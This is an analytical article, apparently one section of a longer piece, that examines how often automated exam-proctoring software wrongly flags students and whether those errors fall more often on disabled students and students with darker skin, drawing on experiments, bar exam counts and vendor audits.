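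A measured difference in movement, such as the one between autistic people and others, doesn't establish that the software flags the groups at different rates. People in general look away very little while listening to someone, more while speaking and most while thinking, according to *Gaze aversion as a cognitive load management strategy in autism spectrum disorder*. *Face-to-face interference in typical and atypical development* reports that autistic participants also looked away more when thinking than when listening. They differed in that they looked away unusually often while listening. One explanation the researchers suggest is that autistic people may start working on the answer earlier.

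A written exam has no such listening phase, so this result isn't evidence that autistic students will look away from an exam more than their classmates. Even if they did, the effect on flags would depend on the product's limits, durations and weights.

Direct evidence about flags is much scarcer. Truthout's *Surveillance Tech Is Wrongly Accusing Disabled Students of Cheating on Tests*, an opinion article, reports that Proctorio often flagged students with ADHD at Miami University in Ohio. It gives no figures and no comparison with other students. Measuring a difference would require comparing the flags of students with and without a condition in the same exams, under the same settings. A university could do this if its privacy rules allow it, since it already has the flags and a record of which students have exam adjustments.

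### What 16 disabled students described

For *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams*, Kwapisz, Ackerman and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 students at American colleges and universities who had official exam adjustments and had used online proctoring in the previous two years. The researchers recruited some of them at their own university and the rest through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Fifteen reported a mental health condition, seven a learning disability (a category that included ADHD), seven a physical disability and three sight loss. Many reported more than one.

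The researchers transcribed the interviews, which were planned to last an hour, and grouped the passages into themes. This method is suited to finding out what students experience and why, but it can't show how common an experience is.

The main finding is that being watched made many of the students anxious, and they began to worry that ordinary movements would look like cheating. Trying to control those movements left them less attention for the exam and made them more anxious. A student with ADHD described trying to sit still and look straight ahead but finding it nearly impossible, and said that anxiety made the stimming worse. For this student, fear of being flagged seems to have increased the movements that could trigger a flag.

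Other students reported actual flags:

- One man said the system had flagged him for stimming and for moving out of the picture because of his disability. In later exams he worried about his involuntary movements.
- One woman leans towards the screen to see better and uses a magnifier. Her exam ended early because she had reached the permitted number of flags. She blamed a strict live proctor, and when she retook the exam, a more lenient one flagged her less often.

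If the woman behaved much the same both times, the number of flags depended heavily on who was watching. She also said she tried to finish exams quickly so there would be fewer flags and less video for her instructor to review.

Another student took pain medicine during exams and explained it aloud to the camera, and sometimes also sent an email to be safe. The email is more reliable if nobody is watching live and the university reviews only some recordings.

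Seven of the 16 students said monitoring affected their focus, but 12 reported anxiety or stress about tests in general, so the interviews can't show how much of that anxiety or stress came from proctoring. The study also had no comparison group of students without disabilities. The researchers counted a lockdown browser as online proctoring, and some students took their exams in testing centres, so not every experience involved software that analyses faces.

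Not all the students objected to being watched. Several accepted monitoring as necessary for preventing cheating or for taking exams at home, and one had taken a quiz from a hospital bed.

Fear could also reduce flags for some students. Several said they sat up straight, stared at the screen or took care to stay in the picture. That may prevent flags under a rule about head movement, but it might not under the system patented by Gleim and colleagues, which also treats completely still eyes as suspicious.

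### A survey of 237 Proctorio users

In *Video Surveillance of Online Exam Proctoring*, Woldeab and Brothen (2021) tested whether students with such fears get lower marks. In autumn 2020 they surveyed 237 of the 332 students who finished a large online course at an American university. Proctorio monitored the final exam and three short exams during the term. Most respondents agreed that proctored exams made them more anxious.

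The researchers separated anxiety about proctored exams from worry about matters such as false flags. Students who were more anxious about proctored exams did somewhat worse on all four exams, with correlations between −0.15 and −0.24 (0 means no relationship, and −1 means marks fall in perfect step with rising anxiety). Worry had practically no correlation with marks. After the researchers accounted for students' general test anxiety, the correlation between proctoring anxiety and final exam marks shrank to −0.07, which could easily be chance. People who fear exams of any kind probably fear proctored ones too.

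Woldeab and Brothen go further than their data support when they conclude that anxiety about proctoring did not directly lower exam performance. Their fullest statistical model predicted the final mark partly from the three earlier exams, which Proctorio had also monitored. If anxiety had lowered a student's marks on all four, the earlier marks would already have reflected much of the effect, leaving little for anxiety to explain. They also had no group that took the same exams without monitoring, and the students who answered the survey had earned more points in the course than those who didn't.

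In the anonymous course evaluation, 22 students expressed concern about Proctorio, anxiety or false flags. Woldeab and Brothen give this as 6.6%, which is the share of everyone who finished the course. Among the 155 students who filled in the evaluation, it was 14%.

The survey also did not establish whether anxious students get more flags. Woldeab and Brothen had Proctorio's suspicion scores for the exam, but they did not report whether anxious or worried students received higher ones. That comparison would have tested part of the loop that Kwapisz and colleagues describe.

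### Cheating without looking away

Some cheating has never required looking away from the screen. A student who knows the questions in advance, for example, has no need to look elsewhere for answers. Smart glasses have made more of this cheating possible, because some models can show text in the lens or play sound next to the ear, so the wearer can receive an answer while facing the exam.

In 2026 this became a practical problem for exam authorities. *AI glasses are aiding cheating in exams. Test-obsessed Asia is ground zero* (Liu, 2026) reported two cases in South Korea in May, in an English test whose results employers often use in hiring. By August, Korean universities were hurrying to revise their exam rules, according to *As AI glasses get harder to detect, universities scramble* (Jung, 2026).

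South China Agricultural University disciplined several students for taking smart glasses and other devices into exam rooms, according to Global Times' *Guangdong university punishes students for using smart glasses to cheat in exams* (2026). Staff were reportedly checking black-framed glasses with particular care.

Sir Ian Bauckham, the head of England's exams regulator, warned in June that traditional invigilation was never designed to handle wearable technology, according to The News International's *Smart glasses could drive next wave of exam cheating, UK watchdog warns* (2026). By then, electronic devices were already behind the most common form of student malpractice in England. An expert quoted in Times Higher Education's *'Checkmate' looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) called a case in New Zealand "the tip of the iceberg" and argued that a ban would not solve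 the problem.

The Chinese and English reports are about exam rooms, where staff can at least inspect glasses. None of the reports measures how many students use smart glasses in exams at home, so nobody should assume that a student who wears glasses and keeps her eyes on the screen is cheating. But a reviewer can learn less from gaze as more cheating students use smart glasses.

The earlier invented figures show by how much. Suppose 60% of students reading notes look back at one off-screen spot ten times, compared with 10% of honest students and 10% of students cheating with smart glasses.

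| Share of cheating students who use smart glasses | Cheating students who return to one spot | Ratio if a student returns to one spot | Ratio if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 6 | 0.44 |
| Half | 35% | 3.5 | 0.72 |
| All | 10% | 1 | 1 |

A ratio below 1 lowers the odds that a student cheated, so watching the screen throughout the exam is evidence against cheating in the top row, weaker evidence in the middle row, and no evidence in the bottom row. A rule that flagged students who looked back at the same spot ten times would flag 10% of honest students in every row, but the share of cheating students it caught would fall from 60% in the top row to 10% in the bottom row.

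## Measuring how often flags are wrong

Somebody has to count how many cheating students and how many honest students a product flags to replace invented likelihood ratios with measured ones. The product's sensitivity is the share of cheating students it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of honest students it flags. An exam board mostly needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged students who did cheat. A vendor can't find this by testing the software alone, because it also depends on the share of students who cheat.

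### An example with 1,000 students

Suppose 20 of 1,000 students cheat, and the software has a sensitivity of 50% and a false positive rate of 10%. It flags 10 of the 20 cheaters and 98 of the 980 honest students, so the positive predictive value is:

10 ÷ (10 + 98) = 9%

A 10% false positive rate means that the software flags 10% of the students who did not cheat, not that 90% of its flags are right. When few students cheat, nearly 90% of the flags can be wrong. The table changes one input at a time.

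| Change | Cheaters flagged | Honest students flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 98 | 9% |
| Sensitivity of 100% instead of 50% | 20 | 98 | 17% |
| False positive rate of 1% instead of 10% | 10 | about 10 | about 50% |
| 200 cheaters instead of 20 | 100 | 80 | 56% |

Even if the software caught every cheater, five flags in six would still be wrong, because it would still flag the same 98 honest students. When cheating is rare, a vendor therefore improves the accuracy of its flags most by cutting the false positive rate.

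The share of students who cheat matters just as much, and nobody knows it. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) cites a review by Newton and Essex of surveys in which 29.9% of students admitted cheating in online exams before the pandemic and 54.7% during it. The reviewers caution that surveys probably underreport cheating. But the surveys don't measure how many students cheat in one particular exam with a camera on. If 30% did, the software in the example would be right about 68% of the students it flagged.

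### What a fair test needs

Anyone testing the software's accuracy has to know who cheated. Real exams rarely reveal this, so testers usually tell some volunteers to cheat and others to be honest. Duolingo's planned experiment would avoid staged cheating by having proctors vote on who cheated, but *AI-assisted Gaze Detection for Proctoring Online Exams* acknowledges that the vote is limited to what the recording shows, so it can't identify a student who cheated out of sight.

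Tests of the software should resemble a real exam. Students should take an exam of normal length in their own rooms, on their own laptops and with something to lose, and any cheating should involve the methods students ordinarily use. The stakes are hard to reproduce when cheating is staged, because a volunteer who has permission to cheat has no reason to fear getting caught.

Anyone who reviews the recordings shouldn't know who had which role. The organisers should also fix the settings and decide what counts as a flag before they see any results. Otherwise they can keep adjusting both until the product looks as good or as bad as they want.

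### The Twente experiment

The University of Twente mock exam described earlier met some of these conditions. Bergmans and colleagues recruited 30 paid volunteers from the 720 students in the computer-science bachelor's programme. The exam imitated one they had all taken before, and the marks didn't count.

The researchers asked six students to cheat in ways they devised themselves, and let them discuss their plans with each other. They asked five others to act nervously by moving, looking around or muttering more than usual. They asked the remaining 19 to behave as they would in a real exam.

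With its default settings, Proctorio put none of the 30 students in its high suspicion band, which starts at 60. The highest level was 51, for an honest student. One of the cheaters scored 13, the third lowest of the 40 recorded attempts.

Six staff members then divided the recordings, with one reviewer per student. The reviewers identified one of the six cheaters and wrongly suspected one honest student, who was among the five acting nervously. They didn't know the students' roles, but they did see Proctorio's findings. They watched a recording in full only if its level was above 30, and only spot-checked it if the level was 20 or lower. The cheater with a level of 13 was therefore unlikely to be noticed, and the reviewers' results depended partly on the software.

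Bergmans and colleagues counted a student as flagged by Proctorio only if its suspicion level was high. Their published results can also be counted using other definitions of "flagged", which give quite different answers. The table counts a student as flagged if any of her attempts met the definition.

| What counts as a flag | Cheaters flagged (of 6) | Honest students flagged (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
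| High suspicion level | 0 | 0 |
| Level in the top 20% of attempts | 1 | 3 |
| Medium level or higher | 3 | 6 |
| At least one abnormality, such as an unusual start time | 2 | 8 |
| Reviewer suspects cheating | 1 | 1 |

Proctorio flagged none of the honest students, but it noted an abnormality for a third of them. It noted one for a third of the cheaters too, so in this group an abnormality was no evidence of cheating.

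A medium level was slightly more informative, since 50% of cheaters received one, compared with 25% of honest students. At those rates, about 4% of medium flags would be correct in a class where 2% cheat. Restarts make the results harder to interpret, because a student who had to begin again had more than one chance of a high level. Three of the four students in the top 20% had restarted.

### What such small numbers allow

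A rate of zero in a small group doesn't mean the true rate is zero. Suppose the software flags each honest student independently with probability p. The chance that it flags none of 24 is (1 − p)²⁴. This falls to 5% when p is about 12%, so the experiment is compatible with any false positive rate up to about 12%. Similarly, flagging none of six cheaters is compatible with a sensitivity of up to about 39%. Both figures are one-sided 95% upper limits.

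Suppose 2% of a class cheated. At the most favorable of these limits, the software would flag 39% of cheaters and 1% of honest students, and 44% of its flags would be right. At the least favorable, it would flag 5% of cheaters and 12% of honest students, and fewer than 1% of its flags would be right.

Bergmans and colleagues put Proctorio's sensitivity at "very close to zero", but six cheaters are too few to establish that. Their better evidence is that they tried to build separate profiles for the cheaters and failed for three of the six. This supports a narrower conclusion about the methods these students used.

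A larger test could be much more informative. If software flagged none of 299 honest students, its false positive rate would probably be below 1%. Researchers would need about 100 people cheating to estimate a sensitivity of around 50% to within ten percentage points. A company that monitors millions of exams could run a test this large.

### Proctorio's objections

When Motherboard reported on the experiment in 2022, Proctorio's spokesperson David Lux pointed to three other studies he described as "multi-disciplinary and with a more robust sample size". His objection to the sample size is sound, and Bergmans and colleagues had raised it themselves. But Motherboard found that none of the three studies was a controlled experiment. They used surveys or statistical models to estimate how common cheating was or what students thought of proctoring, so their larger samples didn't help measure how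 many cheaters the software catches.

The most detailed defence came from The Cheat Sheet, a newsletter on academic cheating that favours proctoring. Its *Interview with an Essay Mill Founder* objects that the six cheaters risked nothing, studied computer science, and were told to concentrate on technical methods that few other students could use. It adds that proctoring products have improved since. It also complains that news reports didn't mention that the software falsely flagged no one, although the sample was too small to either condemn or clear the software.

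The choice of cheating methods is the most serious of these points. Bergmans and colleagues asked for technical cheating because a smaller, informal trial had suggested that Proctorio could hardly detect traditional cheating. The Cheat Sheet reasonably replies that the controlled test then left out the way most students cheat. However, one of the six cheaters used fairly ordinary means, and neither Proctorio nor the reviewer noticed.

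### Secret shoppers

In a newer test, the exam-security company Caveon spent more than a year sending undercover test takers into professional certification and licensing exams with scripted cheating and theft tasks. According to Caveon's *Secret Shopper Data* (2026), proctors missed more than 90% of the tasks, both remotely and in person. When they noticed something, they usually gave a spoken warning and let the exam continue.

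Caveon's test used real exam sessions, so it was more realistic than Twente's. But Caveon sells alternatives to relying on proctors, and it tested proctors rather than automatic flags. Its result also counts tasks instead of people. The test gives no false positive rate because all the secret shoppers were there to cheat, so a proctor who suspected everybody would have scored perfectly.

### Why laboratory figures look better

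Papers on research prototypes often report accuracies of 85% or more. *Proctoring Online Exam Using Eye Tracking* (Yaqub, Mohanty and Suleiman, 2023) describes a system that looks for off-screen gaze and unusual posture while hiding most of the student's face. The test used three people, who were each filmed for two to three minutes and given detailed instructions on how to imitate an exam and attempt to cheat. The combined system classified 85% to 90% of the frames correctly.

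The published results imply that nearly half of those frames showed an abnormal pose, far more than in any ordinary exam, and that the system wrongly marked between 8% and 17% of the normal frames as abnormal. At that rate, it would mark an honest student as abnormal for between 9 and 20 minutes of a two-hour exam. The labels describe poses, so a correct flag means that the person had turned or moved as instructed, and an honest student may also turn or move.

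A high score can also depend on the share of videos that show cheating. *Cheating Detection Pipeline for Online Interviews and Exams* (2021) reports an F1 score of 0.88 on 43 private videos. F1 is a kind of average of sensitivity and positive predictive value, so it changes with the share of cheaters. Suppose both measures were 88% in a collection where half the videos showed cheating, which implies a false positive rate of 12%. In a class where 2% cheat, the same software would flag about 18 cheaters and 118 honest students per 1,000, and its F1 score would drop to 0.23.

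*Multiple Instance Learning for Cheating Detection and Localization in Online Examinations* (2024) reports a different measure, an AUC of 87.58% for single frames. AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen cheating frame above a randomly chosen normal one. It doesn't include a threshold, so an exam board can't use it to work out how many students the system would flag. Errors that are rare per frame still add up over an exam, as they do with head angles.

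Cheating can also be harder to detect in longer clips. Yaqub and colleagues describe another prototype, by Masud and colleagues, that was at least 80% accurate on the shortest clips but only 60% to 80% accurate on clips of 250 frames, which still last only seconds. Longer clips contain more varied behaviour, as an exam does. *A Two-Stage, Object-Centric Deep Learning Framework for Robust Exam Cheating Detection* (2026), which covers exam rooms, calls systems built on head pose and gaze "inherently brittle" and warns that rigid rules may mistake deep thought for cheating. Three people acting out instructions for a few minutes are unlikely to spend much of that time deep in thought.

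### The California bar exam

Real exams involve far more people than experiments, but their records usually show only what the institution decided about each flag. The best-documented case is California's October 2020 bar exam, the state's first online bar exam. The State Bar of California reported that 8,920 of 9,301 examinees took it online. ExamSoft supplied the software that recorded them and generated the flags.

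| Stage | Examinees | Share of online examinees |
|---|---|---|
| Took the exam online | 8,920 | 100% |
| Had their video flagged for review | 3,190 | 36% |
| Received a notice of a possible violation | 432 | 4.8% |
| Had the violation affirmed by 8 January 2021 | 47 | 0.5% |

The number of notices varies slightly between sources. ABA Journal's *California releases bar exam results* reports that 376 notices had not been affirmed by that date. Adding the 47 affirmed and six still pending gives 429, the figure in Bloomberg Tax's *Cheating Scandal Aside, New Remote Bar Looks a Lot Like Old One*. In the same Bloomberg Tax article, a State Bar official calls more than 3,000 flags "not alarming" for an exam of that size.

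The State Bar therefore upheld about 1.5% of the flags. This figure only approximates the positive predictive value. The officials required clear and convincing evidence, so they may have cleared some people who cheated, and some of the 47 may only have broken a minor rule. Bloomberg Tax's *California Bar Exam Pass Rate Spikes in First-Ever Online Test* (2021) lists offences such as leaving the camera's view and having food or drink in the room.

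If only the 47 broke the rules, the software flagged 35% of the examinees who followed them; if all 432 people with notices did, it flagged 32%. For the false positive rate to have been as low as 10%, more than 2,500 of the flagged examinees would have to have broken the rules, over 50 times the number the State Bar confirmed.

The notices also show that a flag can identify a real event but wrongly treat it as a sign of cheating. ABA Journal's *Thousands of California bar exam takers have video files flagged for review* reports that Reginald Dulaney's laptop crashed during the first essay question. He phoned for technical help and later received a notice for using an electronic device. Other notices cited failed audio or eyes that were sometimes out of the camera's view.

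### Other field counts

Other states that held online bar exams that October followed up on far fewer people. ABA Journal's *While many jurisdictions had few or no online bar exam testing violations* reports that New York investigated 13 of 5,150 examinees, or 0.25%, and had already closed nine of those cases. Texas had 1,116 examinees and sent fewer than 20 notices. Tennessee held back the scores of six of its 677 examinees.

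California's rate of notices was about 19 times New York's rate of investigations. Differences in cheating alone are unlikely to explain so large a gap. Each state set its own rules and chose which flags to pursue, so these counts partly reflect how strict the officials were. The counts also leave out how many videos the software flagged in the other states, which an outsider would need to know to compare them properly.

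Universities often can't produce such counts because nobody has reviewed most of the recordings. eCampus News' *ProctorU ends use of software-driven online proctoring* (2021) mentions an audit at the University of Iowa, where teaching staff had reviewed only 14% of flagged sessions. If a university receives 100 flags, reviews 14 and upholds 5, it should divide the 5 by 14 rather than by 100. The result applies to the other 86 flags only if staff chose the 14 at random, and they probably started with the most suspicious ones.

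Maastricht University, which has used Proctorio with only some features switched on, gives no counts either, but its *A closer look at proctoring* says the "vast majority" of irregularities came from students who hadn't followed the procedure correctly. It recommends a practice exam for everyone, which should reduce false flags more cheaply than a better detector would.

A university that wants its own figures could review every flagged session in one large exam, plus a random sample of the unflagged ones. Institutions tend to skip the sample, but without it they learn nothing about the cheaters the software missed, and a product that flagged almost nobody would look very accurate. Even a full review can't find cheating that leaves no trace on the recording, so the measured sensitivity (the share of cheaters the software flags) would be an upper estimate.

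### Whether monitoring deters cheating

A product that catches few cheaters may still discourage cheating. Most of the evidence for this comes from comparing exam marks with and without monitoring. Dendir and Maxwell found that average marks in two online courses with 648 students were 10 to 20 percentage points lower after the courses introduced Respondus Monitor. Proctorio describes a similar pattern in a case study at two institutions, where marks bunched at the top of the scale without monitoring and spread out again with it.

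Less cheating probably explains part of the drop in marks, but monitoring can also lower marks in other ways. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* points out that a before-and-after comparison like Dendir and Maxwell's also includes the effects of stress and any other change between terms. Speth and Burr (2025), in *Impact of proctored examinations on students' performance*, found that pharmacology students scored higher and took longer without monitoring, and thought these differences probably had several causes.

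Participants can also drop out. Bergmans and colleagues cite an experiment by Karim and colleagues in which 30% of participants withdrew from the monitored test and 19% from the unmonitored one. If the two tests lose different kinds of people, comparing the average marks of those who stay no longer isolates the effect of monitoring.

The effect of proctoring on scores also varies a lot in size. Vazquez and colleagues studied 974 economics students (a study Bergmans and colleagues also review) and found that classroom students without a proctor scored 11% to 15% higher than those with one. Among online students, the gap was 5% on the first exam and only 0.8% on the second. Chan and Ahn compared about 2,000 students' scores on unmonitored online exams with their scores on supervised in-person exams and found a correlation of 0.59. They concluded that cheating was either uncommon or didn't help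 much.

All of these comparisons could hold even if the software had detected nobody. At Twente, most students believed that Proctorio would prevent cheating, although it failed to identify the six cheaters. Bergmans and colleagues compared it to a placebo. They suggest that a live invigilator watching a small group, with no recording, would deter casual cheating equally well, but they did not test this.

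Deterrence also makes a flag less likely to be correct. If monitoring deters half of the 20 cheaters in the earlier example, the same software flags five cheaters and 99 honest students, and the share of flags that are correct falls from 9% to 5%.

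## Testing whether errors fall more on some students

The error rates so far cover everyone who took an exam. The software may make more mistakes with some groups of students than with others, so an honest student's chance of being flagged may differ from the overall rate. Checking this requires calculating the rates separately for each group.

### An example with two groups

Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 students each. In both, 2% of students cheat and the software flags half of the cheaters. It also flags 5% of the honest students in group A and 20% of those in group B.

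| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students who cheat | 20 | 20 |
| Cheaters flagged | 10 | 10 |
| Honest students flagged | 49 | 196 |
| Share of flags that are right | 17% | 5% |

The software catches cheaters equally well in both groups, but a flag is much weaker evidence of cheating for a student in group B than for one in group A. A teacher who gives every flag the same weight will suspect four times as many honest students in group B as in group A.

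The overall false positive rate can hide this difference. If group B makes up only a tenth of the students, the overall rate is 6.5%, close to group A's.

### What a fair comparison needs

The groups being compared have to take the same exam under the same settings. Suppose a course with strict settings flags 30% of its students and one with relaxed settings flags 5%, regardless of group. If 80% of group B and 20% of group A take the strict course, the overall flag rates will be 25% for group B and 10% for group A. The whole gap comes from which course the students took.

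Combining courses can also hide a real gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* reports that 26% of Black applicants had applied for positions where a hiring tool put their group at a disadvantage. According to NextShark's *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds*, earlier audits missed the problem because they combined all the jobs, so a group's advantage in some jobs cancelled its disadvantage in others. An audit that combines all of a university's exams could miss a gap for the same reason.

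Counting false flags per student can show a gap between groups that counting them per hour does not. If the software makes one false flag per hour for everyone, a student with 50% extra time in a two-hour exam will get three, and her classmates will get two. The software is no less accurate for her, but her teacher sees more flags. A few bad recordings can also push up a group's average, so a report should give the median and the share of students with at least one flag.

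The hardest part is checking what the students actually did. One way is for a reviewer who can't see the flags to watch a random sample of recordings from each group and note when the student is in view. Suppose a student is out of view for 6 minutes of a one-hour exam, and the software fails to detect her face for another 9 minutes while she is there. The report will show that her face was detected 75% of the time, which combines her absence with the software's errors. The software missed her face for 9 of the 54 minutes she was in view, a missed-face rate of 17%. Researchers can compare this rate between groups without knowing who cheated.

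Groups also overlap, so comparing students by one trait at a time can hide a high flag rate. Suppose a tenth of the women in a class have dark skin, and the software flags 30% of them but 5% of everyone else. It then flags 7.5% of all women and 5% of men, which looks like a minor gap. The 30% rate appears only when the comparison uses sex and skin tone together.

Each further split leaves fewer people in each group, though. Researchers need about 75 honest students per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 5% and 20%, at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a difference between 5% and 10%, they need about 435 per group.

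Sorting students by skin tone is itself difficult. In *TrustSkin*, Cabanas, Pedro and Mery (2025) compared two ways of calculating skin tone from photographs in a test of software that reads facial expressions. They suggest that the widely used one may overlook disparities affecting people with darker skin. Lighting strongly affects both apparent skin tone and the software's chance of finding the face, so a pale student in a dim room may look darker and be harder to detect.

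### Flags in four courses at Louisville

In *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software*, Yoder-Himes, Asif and colleagues (2022) made such a comparison using real exams. They studied one exam from each of four large science and technology courses at the University of Louisville in autumn 2020, all of which used Respondus Monitor. They collected the reports that instructors received on 357 students and rated each student's skin tone from the photo the software took at the start. The table shows the averages.

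| Average per student | Darker skin (41 students) | Medium skin (187) | Lighter skin (129) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags of all kinds | 6.07 | 1.91 | 1.19 |
| "Missing from frame" flags | 4.79 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| Share of exam time flagged | 7.64% | 3.33% | 1.56% |
| Share of exam time with a face detected | 78% | 87% | 92% |

Flags for missing students account for about four fifths of the gap between the darker and lighter groups, so most of the difference arises when the software looks for a face. Differences in how long students took don't explain the gap, because the share of time flagged differs too. Internet interruptions were slightly more common for students with darker skin, but these flags were rare.

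The difference also appeared in the review priorities that teachers use to decide which recordings to open. 82% of students had a low priority, but students with darker skin were significantly more likely to have a medium or high one. By self-reported race, the only significant gap was between Black students, whom the software flagged for an average of 2.80 minutes, and White students, whom it flagged for an average of 0.85 minutes.

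Men and women had similar results on nearly every measure, except that the software detected men's faces slightly less of the time. The YOLOv5 test by Moussi and colleagues also found lower detection for men. They note that earlier studies disagree about whether men's or women's faces are detected better.

Women with darker skin had the clearest disadvantage, with a flag rate 5.6 times that of women with lighter skin and 4.36 times that of women with medium skin. Yoder-Himes and colleagues conclude that women with darker skin also face much more bias than men with darker skin, but the evidence for that comparison is weaker. The study included only 24 of these women and 17 of these men. Face detection was similar for the two groups, at 78% for the women and 81% for the men. Among students with lighter skin, it was 92% for women and 94% for men.

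### Whether the students behaved differently

A higher flag rate for students with darker skin could be accurate if they cheated more or left the picture more often. The researchers watched the recordings still available for 298 students and found no significant difference by skin tone, race or sex in signs of cheating, noise, or how many students moved out of view or covered part of their faces.

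They noted possible cheating by 12 students, for reasons such as a second screen or repeated looks off camera. None of the 12 was Black, nine were White, and ten were in the medium skin tone group. Twelve cases are too few to establish that the groups cheat at the same rate, but they do not suggest that cheating explains the extra flags.

The software did not pick out these 12 students well either. It rated eight as low priority, two as medium and two as high, and their median number of flags was two. A teacher who opened only the medium- and high-priority recordings would have missed the eight and reviewed about 60 other students. Nobody confirmed that the 12 had cheated, so these figures don't measure the software's sensitivity.

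### Limits of the Louisville study

With 41 students in the darker group, the size of the gap is uncertain. If 12 of 41 students get a flag, for example, the true rate for such students could be from about 18% to 45%. Extreme recordings can also distort the average. One of the 12 possible cheaters had 57 flags, and a single student like that would raise the darker group's average by 1.4. The researchers used tests based on ranks, so a few extreme values are unlikely to explain the statistical significance, but the ratio of 6.07 to 1.19 is imprecise.

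The skin tone ratings were coarse. When a second person rated 40 of the photos on a six-step scale, the two raters chose the same step only 47% of the time but were within one step of each other 97.5% of the time, so the study merged the six steps into three groups. Random rating errors usually make a gap look smaller, but dim rooms could have made it look larger, since the ratings came from the exam photos and a poorly lit student may have looked darker. Dim lighting can't be the whole explanation, though, because the gap between Black and White students doesn't depend on the skin tone ratings.

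Lighting may explain part of the gap more directly. Students with darker and medium skin more often had the light behind them or to the side. The difference was small, and the position of the light was unrelated to flags among students as a whole. But the researchers didn't record how bright the light was, so they couldn't test whether dim light caused more missed faces for students with darker skin.

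If it did, the software would still have put those students at a disadvantage, but a lamp might reduce the problem. Yoder-Himes and colleagues object to making students responsible for the lighting. Telling students with dark skin to add light to their faces reminds them just before an exam that the software treats them differently, and the researchers argue that such reminders can lower performance.

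The check on behaviour was also rough. It recorded only whether a student ever left the picture, so leaving once counted the same as leaving 20 times. The study therefore can't give a missed-face rate or the share of flags that were false. Some students are missing from the data because the software often recorded no video when the connection was slow.

Despite these limits, there is good evidence that the 2020 version flagged students with darker skin more often in these courses, and fairly good evidence that this was mainly because it failed to detect their faces. The results don't show how large the gap is in the current version or in other products, or whether any instructor treated a student unfairly because of a flag. The university's records listed only three cases in which the software's output supported an allegation of cheating, but instructors told the researchers that many suspicions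 never reach those records.

### Respondus's test on one-minute clips

Respondus's own test, described by Klum and Smetters, produced much more favourable results. It used Casual Conversations, the public video collection mentioned earlier. According to *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues, 2021), the collection contains about fifteen one-minute clips of each of 3,011 paid adults, filmed in five American cities. The participants gave their own age and gender, and eight raters judged each person's skin tone.

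The raters used the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types and was designed to describe how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. Hazirbas and colleagues acknowledge that three of the types cover white skin, two cover brown and only one covers black. A result for type 6 therefore combines people whose skin tones differ a good deal.

The 2022 version of Respondus Monitor reported a missing person 126 times in the 45,186 clips. Respondus staff reviewed each case and excluded those in which the person really was missing or the video was excessively blurred. That left the 92 missed-face errors, or 0.2% of clips. The error rate did not differ significantly between men and women. The oldest group, aged 78 to 87, had a higher rate than the others, but that rate came from one error in 135 clips.

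In normal light, no skin tone had a higher error rate than all the others. In dark clips, people with the darkest skin had significantly more errors. Klum and Smetters write that the effect "disappears when lighting is controlled for", but it disappears only in the well-lit clips. Everyone in the dark clips had poor light, and the gap remained. A student who takes an evening exam under a weak lamp is in conditions like those in the dark clips.

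The newer models improved on these clips, making 18 errors in 2025, or 12 after the company controlled for poor lighting. Klum and Smetters concede that so few errors can't support meaningful comparisons between groups, but they still say that the models' precision has turned fairness into "a footnote rather than a headline". That goes too far, because without a count for each group, readers can't tell whether the 18 errors were spread evenly or nearly all involved people with the darkest skin.

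There is another reason the 2025 result may make the software look better than it is. In the 2022 paper, Respondus said it would add the Casual Conversations clips to the tests it runs on new algorithms. If it did, its developers could see how each new version performed on these clips and fix the errors they found. The models may then do better on these clips than on videos the developers haven't seen, which would be a stricter test.

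### Why both results can be true

An error rate per clip sounds much lower than the same rate over a whole exam. If each minute had a 0.2% chance of an error, and the minutes were independent, the chance of at least one error in an hour would be:

1 − 0.998⁶⁰ = 11%

At the 2025 rate of 0.04%, it would be about 2%. But false flags in different minutes of an exam aren't independent, because causes such as a dark room persist. So fewer students than this would get a false flag, but those students would get several each.

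The error rate in the clip test implies far fewer flags per exam than the Louisville researchers found. At the 2022 rate, a student would get 0.12 missed-face flags per hour, or about 0.24 in a two-hour exam. At Louisville, students with lighter skin averaged 0.83 "missing from frame" flags, and those with darker skin averaged 4.79. Some of these flags were correct, since students did leave the picture, but the clip test probably underestimates errors in exams for everyone.

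One reason is the length of the clips. Suppose the software sets a flag after 20 seconds without a face. If it loses someone's face 45 seconds into a one-minute clip, the clip ends before the flag appears. In an exam, the recording would continue and the student would get the flag.

People also behave differently in exams than in the clips. Klum and Smetters note that the clips don't include people resting their heads on their hands. At Louisville, many students did this, wiped their faces or moved so close to the screen that the camera cut off their chin and mouth. If a detector is already close to failing on a dark face in dim light, a hand on the cheek may make it fail. The gap in failure rates between skin tones could then be larger in exams than in the clips, even with identical software.

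The studies also used different versions of the software. The Louisville exams took place in autumn 2020, and Respondus ran its tests in 2022 and 2025, so some of the difference in results may come from improvements to the software. Nobody has published results for an old and a new version on the same exam recordings, so any improvement can't be separated from the effects of clip length and behaviour.

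Respondus could help answer the question because some students let it use their exam videos for research. Klum and Smetters say the company's staff have consistently found no significant differences in these videos by age, gender or skin tone after controlling for covered or badly framed faces and poor lighting or equipment. Researchers labeled the videos by approximate group. Privacy rules prevent Respondus from sharing the videos, but it could publish the number of students, hours and errors in each group, with and without those controls. The figures without controls would be closer to what students experience.

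### Independent audits since 2024

A July 2024 audit covers a similar flag in HackerRank's online tests for job applicants. HackerRank's system takes webcam pictures during the test and sets a "no face" flag if 90% of a session's pictures contain no face. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results (HackerRank's Image Analysis System)* (2024) reports that practically none of the test pictures triggered a flag in any group, so the rate of not being flagged was 1.000 for every group.

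The pictures came from FairFace, the same collection Satheesan had used to test the OpenCV models, which missed more than half of the Black faces. HackerRank's result suggests that a good detector can find nearly all the faces in FairFace. That weakens Proctorio's argument that unsuitable pictures explain Satheesan's result, although it doesn't show which models Proctorio used in exams.

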